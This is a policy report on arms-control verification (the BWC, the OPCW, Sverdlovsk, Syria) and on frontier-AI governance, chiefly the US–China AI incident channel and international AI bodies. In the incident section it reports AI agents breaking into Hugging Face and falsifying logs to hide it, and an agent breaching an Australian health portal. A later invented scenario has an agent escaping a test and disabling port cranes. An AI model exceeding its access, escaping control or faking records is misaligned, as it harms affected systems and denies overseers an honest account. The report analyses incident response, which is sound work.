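The biological ban depends on purpose, so a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to make a weapon. Members must also destroy any biological weapons they have, refuse to help others acquire them, and enforce the ban at home, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused member may have a veto.

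The Soviet Union had long refused to admit foreign inspectors, and Western governments doubted that inspectors could tell a weapons laboratory from a vaccine laboratory. Western governments also thought that a country that cheated would gain little from biological weapons because they were so unreliable, which made it easier to sign a treaty without checks. Soviet leaders did not share this belief.

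### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union expanded its weapons programme just after signing the treaty. According to Wasil and colleagues, Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian organisation that ran much of the work, dates from 1973. It employed over 50,000 people and produced large quantities of anthrax bacteria and smallpox virus, some of which were prepared for delivery by intercontinental missile.

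In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The United States asked for an explanation the next year, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Several Western scientists found this plausible, since people can catch anthrax from infected animals. Nobody outside the Soviet Union had a right to inspect the site, so the argument continued until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible.

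A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson then found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory on 2 April 1979. Animals had died in villages farther along the same line. Local pathologists had also hidden tissue samples from the KGB, and these showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria.

None of this required advanced technology, so a few inspectors with a weather record and permission to interview the families could probably have disproved the meat story in 1979. This is the best evidence that inspections would have helped even in biology, though Moscow would have had to let the inspectors in. Western governments instead learned the programme's true size from two of its scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, who reached the United States in 1992.

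### Voluntary declarations and a failed protocol

In 1986 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange yearly declarations on subjects such as high-security laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks. They later added biodefence programmes and vaccine plants. The Soviet Union took part but did not declare its biological weapons.

Shearer and colleagues (2024) explain in *BWC confidence building measures* that the declarations are not legally binding and that nobody has the job of analysing them. Until 2021, no more than half of the members sent one in any year. The number rose to 106 in 2023 and to 113 in 2024, about 60% of the 189 members, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025). The increase is welcome, but the totals don't show whether the declarations are accurate.

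In the 1990s, members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add a way to verify compliance. After experts had studied possible methods, governments spent six years negotiating a protocol that would have required declarations, visits and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, which ended the talks. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that a cheat could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". Wasil and colleagues write that the United States also feared exposing companies' trade secrets.

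The two objections are compatible, since inspectors could miss a hidden weapons laboratory and still learn a drug company's secrets during a routine visit. But they suggest opposite remedies, because inspectors would need more access to catch cheats and less to protect companies. Supporters of the protocol could fairly reply that even unreliable visits would have made cheating riskier than it is with no visits.

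In 2006, the treaty instead got a support unit of three people, which members enlarged to four in 2022. The unit organises meetings and collects the declarations.

### Five days left

The same 2022 conference put verification back on the agenda after a 21-year deadlock and set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group decides by consensus. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), one of the daily reports on the talks by Richard Guthrie, an independent observer.

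The need for consensus can stop even routine business. In December 2025, 119 delegations arrived in Geneva for the treaty's three-day annual meeting, but they could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure and closed the meeting on its first day, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). About a dozen delegations spoke, and none explicitly supported Russia's position, CBW Events reported.

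By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5% of the working group's draft report. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) adds that they had settled nearly all of the remaining passages on verification. However, those passages list what future discussions of verification might cover, and inspections are still a long way off.

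The percentage also overstates the progress, because delegates settled the easy paragraphs first. At the start of the session, the chair had set aside two of the worst disputes, over whether the new bodies must also work by consensus and what the annual meeting may decide. Governments also disagree about trade in biological materials and equipment. According to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the American non-profit NTI, some countries want easier access for peaceful work and others want to keep the right to refuse dangerous exports. All agreement so far is provisional, so one unresolved paragraph could undo the rest.

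If the report passes, it would recommend two permanent mechanisms, one to review new science and one to organise help for poorer members. The chair told delegates in August that researchers were reportedly already using AI to design viruses not seen in nature. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned the same month that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The group's last talks run from 7 to 11 December 2026. A conference in 2027 will then decide what to do with the results, and the next is not due until 2032.

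If someone used a biological weapon, the UN secretary-general could send experts to investigate under rules that date from 1989. In October 2026 Russia and 17 other countries, including China and Iran, asked for a review of those rules, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026). Rules that old may well need updating, but a revision could take away the secretary-general's current power to start an investigation without the Security Council's approval.

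### How the OPCW checks

Several events in the late 1980s helped governments agree on the chemical treaty. Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens, the Soviet Union accepted the principle of compulsory inspections in 1987, and the Cold War ended. Governments signed the treaty in January 1993, and it took effect in April 1997.

| | Biological treaty | Chemical treaty |
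|---|---|---|
| Members | 189 | 193 |
| Permanent staff | 4 | About 500 |
| Declarations | Yearly, not legally binding | Compulsory |
| Routine inspections | None | About 240 industrial sites in a normal year |
| If a member suspects another | Consultations or a complaint to the Security Council | Also a challenge inspection |
| Penalties short of the Security Council | None | Members can suspend a violator's rights and recommend sanctions |

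The OPCW spends between €80 million and €90 million a year. Its work starts with each government declaring any chemical weapons it has, the plants that made them, and the civilian factories that handle certain chemicals. The treaty sorts these chemicals into three lists, called schedules. The first contains substances with almost no peaceful use, such as the nerve agent sarin. The third contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which was a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Any other toxic chemical also counts as a weapon if someone intends to use it as one, so the treaty allows chlorine for treating water but bans its use in a bomb.

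Inspectors stayed at the destruction plants while the plants were operating, and they still check a sample of civilian factories. About 5,000 industrial sites are open to inspection and the agency makes 240 visits a year, so the average site would be inspected about once every 20 years. The agency visits the most sensitive plants much more often.

Any member of the treaty can request a challenge inspection of a particular place it suspects, declared or not, and the accused government cannot refuse. The Executive Council can stop a request only if three-quarters of its 41 members, or 31, vote to do so within 12 hours. The accused government can, however, wait up to four and a half days after the inspectors arrive before letting them inside the perimeter, and it can cover equipment unrelated to chemical weapons.

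No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. One reason is that the accuser can easily end up worse off. Suppose a government is 70% sure that a rival is hiding weapons at a site, and inspectors would have a 50% chance of finding any weapons there. The inspection has a 35% chance of proving the accusation and a 65% chance of finding nothing. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser should still think the rival is slightly more likely guilty than innocent (about 54%), but the rival can tell the world that inspectors have cleared it. The accuser may also have revealed how it knew where to look, and can expect a challenge in return.

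Governments have preferred asking questions to requesting challenge inspections. In 2021, 45 countries used another procedure in the Chemical Weapons Convention to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and Russia denied any responsibility. The threat of a challenge inspection may still deter some cheating, but none has taken place in nearly three decades, so a government planning to cheat has little reason to expect one.

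### The end of the declared stocks

Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and finished destroying it in September 2017. The United States destroyed its last declared weapon, a rocket filled with sarin, in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, which completed the destruction of all declared stocks. Both countries missed the treaty's final deadline of April 2012, mainly because burning or neutralising old munitions safely is slow and expensive. The other members tolerated the delay because inspectors could see the work continuing.

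Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004 and declared its mustard gas, but kept secret some artillery shells and bombs filled with it. The OPCW learned of them only after rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011 and the new government declared them.

### Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American bombing of Bashar al-Assad's forces, after a sarin attack that August killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. Russia and the United States agreed on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons, and Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes. The removal was unusually fast for a disarmament effort, and ships carried the last of the declared weapons out of the country in June 2014, during the civil war.

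Syria's declaration was incomplete. OPCW experts found traces of nerve agents that it did not explain, and Syria amended it repeatedly as they asked more questions. In April 2017 another sarin attack killed about 90 people in Khan Shaykhun. Investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government, and in November Russia vetoed an extension of their mandate.

In June 2018 OPCW members bypassed the veto by voting 82 to 24 to let the agency itself identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Its investigators have since attributed several sarin and chlorine attacks to the Syrian air force. In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's rights to vote and hold office in the organisation, but this mattered little to the Syrian government, which was winning its war. Wasil and colleagues describe the case as largely unresolved in 2024, with Russia still protecting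 Assad in the Security Council.

The matter reopened only after Assad fell in December 2024, when Syria's new authorities let OPCW teams visit places he had never declared. The agency knew what to ask because it had kept a list of its unanswered questions for a decade.

### Poison in small amounts

In March 2018, less than six months after Russia destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent. Both survived, but a local woman who later came across the poison died. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed the identity of the substance but not who had used it. In 2019 the treaty's members added Novichoks to its first schedule. The laboratories also found a Novichok in samples from the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny after he collapsed in 2020. Russia denies carrying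 out either attack.

Individual governments have imposed the penalties. In July 2026 Britain sanctioned seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over the Salisbury attack and a different chemical that it believes killed Navalny in 2024, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026).

Ukraine accuses Russia of using chemicals on the battlefield, and the United States has concluded that it did. The OPCW said in 2024 that the evidence it had received was "insufficiently substantiated", as Wasil and colleagues report. It later found tear gas, which the treaty bans in warfare, in samples from the front line, but did not say who had used it. Russia has lost its seat on the Executive Council in a vote by other members, but their only way to make it admit investigators is a challenge inspection.

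An assassin needs only a few grams of nerve agent, which a small laboratory can make. A system designed to stop armies from stockpiling thousands of tonnes will probably miss such a small amount, even if it works well.

### Did the inspectors make the difference?

Wasil and colleagues call inspection powers vital to the OPCW and say that the lack of them undermined the biological weapons treaty. The size of the secret Soviet programme supports their view.

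Inspections uncover violations, so counting known violations would not settle which treaty works better. The chemical treaty's record looks worse than it otherwise might, partly because investigators went to Syria and published what they found. The US government says that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes, but it publishes little of its evidence, and no international body can check the claim.

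A rival explanation is that chemical weapons had lost their military value. Well-equipped soldiers have masks and protective suits, and ordinary bombs are more reliable. The US Congress ordered most of the American stock destroyed in 1985, eight years before the treaty, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their weapons. The two largest stocks would therefore probably have shrunk a great deal without the OPCW. The agency's contribution was to prove to other countries that the weapons were gone, which may have made it easier for smaller countries to give up theirs.

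Syria counts to some extent against both theories. Chemical weapons still had military value there because they worked against rebels and civilians without masks, so Assad kept using them even while inspectors were investigating.

The other objection is that biology is harder to inspect. Inspectors can weigh plutonium or count shells, but microbes multiply. A single bacterium that divides every 30 minutes could produce about a trillion descendants in 20 hours, so a government can destroy its stock before a visit and regrow it afterwards from a hidden vial.

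Experience suggests that this makes inspection harder but not useless. American and British experts who visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 saw equipment that looked wrong for peaceful work, but their hosts said it was defensive and the visitors could not prove otherwise. When UN inspectors visited Iraq's main biological weapons plant in 1991, after the Gulf War, Iraqi officials said it made animal feed. The inspectors eventually traced imports of tens of tonnes of nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than Iraq's hospitals could have needed, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons agents.

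The inspectors were slow, taking four years to uncover Iraq's biological weapons program, and they had an advantage because Iraq had been defeated and could not easily turn them away. But they uncovered the program by tracing purchases and did not need to find any microbes.

The biological treaty may also have achieved more than its critics allow. CBW Events points out that biological weapons have not spread in the way many people feared 50 years ago, and gives the treaty much of the credit. The treaty probably deserves some, because it made the weapons shameful to own, so a government that wants them has to hide them from its own citizens as well as from foreigners. But the weapons' unreliability would also have put many governments off, and the treaty did not stop the government most determined to have them.

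## The US–China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents five days after the American treasury secretary proposed it. Neither government has published more than a sentence about the channel, and as of 5 December 2026 neither had announced that it was open. The OPCW, by contrast, has about 500 staff and a treaty that took decades to negotiate.

### How the two governments got there

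American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The next month Ruhl, a researcher at the philanthropic organisation Founders Pledge, proposed an AI hotline between the two countries. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. This was an informal norm that nobody could check. It was probably easy to agree to, since neither president had shown any wish to leave that decision to a machine.

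After Geneva, the two governments held no formal AI dialogue for two years, as Xiao Qian (2026) of Tsinghua University in Beijing points out. Xi and President Trump agreed in May 2026 to resume the talks.

The main reason for resuming talks seems to have been Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that the American company Anthropic released only to a limited group. Karson and Koh think Mythos changed the Trump administration's approach to frontier AI and led to an executive order strengthening government oversight of such models. They found that Chinese specialists were also worried about it. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the two leaders agreed during Trump's visit to Beijing to hold talks between their governments. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that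 both sides feared terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse AI.

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said at the time that the two countries would probably start talks within four to eight weeks on a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from such groups. The dialogue actually began in September, and the published results of that month's summit do not mention a protocol. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said in the meantime that Washington wanted to talk because it feared losing the AI race.

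On 20 September Bessent proposed an AI alert system to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that he kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Keeping the issues separate probably helped, as it did in 1963, when Moscow and Washington took the hotline out of their disarmament proposals. The White House announced the agreement on 25 September, the last day of Xi's state visit to Washington.

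Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng lead both the AI dialogue and the two countries' trade talks. They held the dialogue's first session during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. This was convenient because the two teams already met regularly, but it means a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the AI dialogue. The current trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027.

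### Two accounts of one agreement

The two governments issued separate accounts of what they had agreed. The White House promised a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", which Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The Chinese account, in China Central Television's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), lists AI seventh among eight points of consensus.

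| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence | Artificial intelligence |
| Dialogue | The two countries have established it | The two countries agree to establish it |
| Next session | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| Military memorandum on crisis communication | Not mentioned | To follow as soon as possible |

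The White House says both leaders agreed to use the new term. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, so a literal reading would exclude nearly every system now in use. Trump evidently means AI in general, and the difference will probably matter little in practice, but a government that wanted to keep quiet about an embarrassing accident could use the literal meaning as an excuse.

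More importantly, both accounts leave out the kind of technical detail found in the 1963 hotline memorandum, which named the cities on the cable route and specified who would pay for each stretch. That line opened 71 days after the signing. If the AI channel had taken as long, it would have opened on 5 December 2026. The comparison is a little unfair, because negotiators in 1963 had worked out the technical details before they signed, while the leaders in 2026 announced the channel first and left the details for later.

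The two presidents described their aims very differently. Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI". At the White House two days later, Xi said that AI must stay "always under human control", according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026). A hotline does not regulate anyone's AI, so Trump could accept one without changing his position. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can currently support.

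### Shenzhen and the missing session

On 10 November Bessent said the two sides also expected to compare how they test advanced models before release. He said the dialogue's purpose was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to VOA, no written statement from the meeting contains this understanding. In its account, the Chinese foreign ministry says the two countries should keep AI under human control but does not mention limits on military systems.

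The understanding covers much more than the 2024 statement but is harder to apply, because governments can disagree about which operations are "major" more easily than about whether a nuclear weapon has been used. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

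Kitsch Liao, of the Atlantic Council's Global China Hub, warns that commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. An officer who approves every recommendation would still satisfy Bessent's wording. The understanding rests on one minister's account of a conversation and deserves little weight until Beijing confirms it.

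The governments had set the next session of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper. There is no public report that it took place, and neither government has published any results. They may have met without announcing it or postponed the session. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, Sky News Arabia reports.

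Meanwhile, relations have become more strained. In November the United States tightened its chip controls and tried to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries' data centres. On 4 December the Chinese foreign ministry warned against a "technological iron curtain", according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*.

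### What counts as an incident

Analysts have likely triggers in mind, and VOA cites two incidents from 2026. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

Whether either incident would have justified a message to Beijing depends on the test for notification. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests notifying when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Karson and Koh would require a danger to life or property that calls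 for an urgent, large-scale response. Their test excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse.

| Proposed test | Hugging Face break-in | Australian health portal | Shutdown of a Chinese hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triolo: unauthorised access in either country | Probably yes | No | Yes |
| Chan: serious physical or economic harm | Probably no | Unclear | Yes |
| Karson and Koh: urgent, large-scale danger | Probably no | Probably no | Probably yes |

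Triolo's test would catch accidents early, but it could produce so many messages that officials stopped reading them carefully. Chan's would produce few, and some would come after the damage. Any two-country channel would also leave out third countries harmed by an incident, such as Australia, where an American company's system caused the breach.

The governments have also not said who will staff the channel, how quickly they must send or answer a message, or whether the sender must provide updates. Triolo expects the governments will need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. The staff would therefore need a way to contact their presidents as well as each other.

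Updates matter because the first report of an accident is often wrong. The 1986 nuclear convention requires governments to keep correcting and adding to their reports. If the AI channel has no such rule, Beijing might receive one alarming message and then nothing for days.

### Companies usually know first

The Soviet government owned the reactor at Chernobyl, but its leaders still did not get an accurate report at first. Private companies own the most advanced American AI models, and their engineers will usually be the first to see signs of trouble, in the companies' own records. A company that reports an accident may face lawsuits, lose customers or help a competitor, so it has some of the same reasons to keep quiet as a government that fears trade restrictions after a disease outbreak.

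Triolo says both governments would first need to require large AI companies to report serious incidents. Karson and Koh describe the reporting systems in both countries as underdeveloped, but would set up the channel anyway because those systems might take too long to mature. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, recently suggested that AI could have compulsory incident reporting like civil aviation's, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*.

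An example with invented numbers suggests how much this matters. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the company notices an accident promptly. If each earlier step succeeds, suppose there is a 60% chance that the company tells its government in time, a 70% chance that the government decides to pass on the warning, and an 80% chance that the other government reads it and acts in time. The warning succeeds only if all four happen, and the chance of that is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 30%.

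| Improvement | Chance that the warning succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| The other government always acts in time | 38% |
| Companies tell their government 95% of the time | 48% |
| Both | 60% |

In this example, better reporting by companies would help more than a perfect response from the government that receives the warning. It would help slightly less than having both governments always pass warnings on and act on them in time, which would raise the chance to 54%. Real figures could be quite different, and a legal duty alone would not get companies to report 95% of the time. They would also need to know what to report, whom to call at night and what the government would do with the information. Still, each government could work on company reporting at home without the other's consent.

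### The IAPS design

After the May summit, Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published the most detailed public outline of such a channel. They would limit it to the United States and China, which lead in frontier AI, because two governments can agree more easily than twenty. Its messages would contain technical facts about incidents, but no blame, secret intelligence or wider disputes over AI policy.

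Using the channel would be voluntary, so Karson and Koh call its messages "notifications" and avoid "reporting", which suggests a legal duty. Officials would also exchange routine messages between emergencies to get to know each other and check that the line works. The agreement would include provisions for renewal and could later expand to more countries or kinds of cooperation.

The channel would cover dangers that both governments want to avoid, such as malfunctions, loss of control over an AI system, and theft or misuse by criminals. The governments would use other channels for attacks they attributed to a state. This would keep accusations out of this one, but attribution can take weeks, and the channel may be most useful while nobody knows whether an event was an attack or an accident. The exclusion would therefore work best if it applied only after a government had made an accusation.

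Karson and Koh want civilian agencies to run the channel because military contacts are more likely to break down during a political dispute. For the United States, they suggest the State Department, which already runs the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main contact with frontier AI companies. Their Chinese counterparts could be the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI and has technical staff and close ties to the leadership. If the channel stays with Bessent and He, the governments will still need to bring in officials from agencies like these, since trade negotiators cannot judge what a runaway AI agent is doing.

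China might demand concessions for taking part, as it has over earlier channels. Karson and Koh argue that it has less reason to do so when both governments expect to benefit. They cite China's 2025 emergency plan, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, as a sign that China does expect to benefit. In September the two governments also agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, but there is no public evidence that China received anything specifically for accepting the channel.

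Ruhl's earlier proposal is broader because it covers military as well as civilian systems. The governments could either build a new line or agree to discuss AI on the existing ones. In his example, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and Washington would want to tell the Chinese military quickly that the drone's actions were unintended. He also suggests that each country give notice of major AI training runs and new military AI systems.

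The drone example is a good reason to include the armed forces somewhere, since a malfunctioning weapon could start a war much sooner than a malfunctioning chatbot could. They could use a separate channel, however. The two militaries are still negotiating a memorandum on crisis communication, which could cover drones while civilian agencies deal with companies' models. Notice of training runs would be harder to get than notice of missile tests, which are visible from space anyway, because training runs are commercial and military secrets.

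In *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency happens. Karson and Koh's routine messages would help to create that habit. The first conversations do not need to cover sensitive subjects. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University, thinks a conversation about how each country sees the risks is the most realistic short-term goal.

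### An invented incident, hour by hour

In the following example, the incident, times and message details are invented, but the agencies and rules follow the IAPS outline.

1. At 2 a.m. in Washington, which is 3 p.m. in Beijing, engineers at an American company discover that an AI agent has escaped from a test. It is running on rented computers in several countries and has disabled the cranes at four ports, two of them in China.
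2. At 3 a.m. the company shuts down the copies it can reach and calls CAISI.
3. By 4 a.m. American officials have decided that the incident qualifies. It is sudden, it endangers people and property on a large scale, and there is no sign that a government ordered it.
4. At 4:30 a.m. the State Department sends a written notice to the Chinese foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration. The notice explains what happened and when, lists the addresses of the computers involved, and says what the Americans do not yet know. It leaves out the model's design.
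5. At 4:40 a.m. a Chinese duty officer acknowledges the notice, under standing instructions that let staff do so without asking their leaders.
6. At 7 a.m. China replies. Its technicians have found the same addresses in the ports' records and told Chinese internet companies to block them. They report trouble at a third Chinese port and ask whether other copies are still running.
7. The Americans send an update that evening, and both sides review the case at their next routine meeting.

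Without the notice, Chinese officials would know only that American software was shutting down their ports. The notice is more convincing than a simple assurance because it helps the Chinese stop the damage, which a real attacker would rarely want to do, though it does not prove that the Americans are innocent. The second step is probably the weakest, because the company might spend the hour, or the whole day, talking to its lawyers instead.

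### Doubts about the channel

Chinese officials left several American calls unanswered in earlier crises, and they could ignore AI warnings too. Karson and Koh propose using civilian agencies, keeping the messages technical and using the line regularly. This would probably help, but a civilian host does not guarantee a prompt reply, since the Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador in 2001. Putting the warning in writing is a better safeguard, because technicians in Beijing can block an address even if their leaders refuse to speak to Washington. Written warnings would not help, though, if China had the accident and did not report it.

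The Americans also have reason to worry about leaks. Trump has said he does not want to share America's technological lead, and a notice could reveal a company's mistake or a weakness that hackers could exploit. Triolo thinks that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the governments protect sensitive information. A standard form that left out model designs and intelligence sources would remove much of the risk. Some would remain, because a hospital needs to know how an intruder got in to keep it out, and criminals could use the same information.

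A government could also falsely describe its own attack as an accident. The rule against discussing attacks by states would not prevent this, because the government would not admit to an attack. The usual reply, that a rival can check the message and will remember a lie, is weaker for AI incidents than it was in 1967, when Soviet ships could see where the American carriers were. Investigators may be able to tell from a network's records what an agent did, but not whether anyone told it to. The channel is therefore likely to be more useful for limiting damage than for establishing what the other side intended.

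Gilad Abiri (2026), writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin, welcomes the channel but points out that it works only after something has gone wrong. He thinks the next round of talks should cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system. The danger is that politicians will treat a hotline as a substitute for such precautions. Ruhl answers that a hotline is one layer of defence and that most measures should aim at prevention. There is little sign so far that the channel has displaced anything stricter, since Trump opposed international controls on AI before he agreed to the channel.

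Silence could also falsely reassure Chinese officials, who may conclude that nothing has happened when American officials do not know whether anything has. Routine messages would not solve this problem, because an American official could honestly report a week without incidents while a company was still deciding whether to tell the government about one.

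## International bodies and voluntary commitments for frontier AI

The US–China channel leaves out every other country, even though an American company's AI agent has already breached a health portal in Australia. Other governments have been working on frontier AI through the United Nations, a network of testing institutes, a new organisation in Shanghai and voluntary pledges. By late 2026, these international bodies could study AI, discuss it and test the models that companies chose to hand over, but they could not force any company or government to act.

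### The UN panel, the institutes and Shanghai

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to review the evidence on what AI can do and what harm it may cause. Its 40 members serve as individuals and do not tell governments which policies to adopt. The United States voted against their appointment. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said the panel should help the world separate "science from slop", as Gokmen (2026) reports in *UN chief urges countries to push for joint AI rules without delay*.

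On 21 September 2026 the panel published its first thematic brief, on AI safety and the loss of human control. Guterres encouraged experts at frontier companies and safety institutes to work with the panel, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). He had to ask because the panel has no right to see a company's unreleased models or internal records. It can summarise what scientists already know but is badly placed to find out what a company has not disclosed.

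The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Assembly created along with the panel, is a meeting open to all UN members. At the first one, in Geneva in July 2026, Guterres called for a global system to govern AI and a ban on weapons that choose their own targets, according to Africanews' *UN Chief calls for AI regulation* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that he later said 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI before. The Dialogue has widened participation in AI talks, but it makes no binding decisions, and there is no sign yet that it has changed how anyone builds AI.

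The network of national AI safety and security institutes deals more directly with AI models. Ten members founded it in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a founding member. The members met for the second time at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*. The network's current name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, omits the word "safety".

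In joint exercises, several of the institutes have given the same model the same tests and compared the results. Small differences in set-up changed the scores, so the exercises were worth doing before anyone wrote such tests into a treaty. But the network has no treaty or inspectors, and most of its members depend on companies for access. Money is probably not the main obstacle. Britain's institute alone has had about £66 million a year, which is substantial even compared with the €171.4 million that the IAEA budgeted for verification worldwide in 2026.

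China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, according to Gokce (2026) in *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*. Twenty-nine countries, including China, Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. WAICO will have its headquarters in Shanghai and aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xinhua's summary of the agreement does not mention a budget, inspectors or penalties.

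So far China has mostly offered access. The day after the signing, President Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* reports that Guterres attended and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi had launched in 2023. One year from proposal to signature is fast for a standing agency, but it was easier because the United States was not involved and nobody had to accept an inspection.

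### The Seoul pledges and the companies' forum

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, signed up to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025, stating the level at which risks would be intolerable. It also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

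The promise to publish a framework is easy to check. In 2025, METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, found that 12 of the 20 signatories had done so. The more important part of the promise is hard to check, because each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether its models have crossed them. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without details of its safety tests. Google, which had published a report some weeks after the release, said it was honouring its commitments. There was no agreed deadline for such reports and nobody to rule on the dispute, so each side could maintain its position.

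Governments could have strengthened the pledges at the Paris summit but did not. Olson complained in *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe* that the summit's statement favoured vague goals such as "trustworthy" AI over the earlier promises about testing. The United States still refused to sign it, and Vice President JD Vance warned against "excessive regulation". Britain also declined, saying the statement was not clear enough about global governance.

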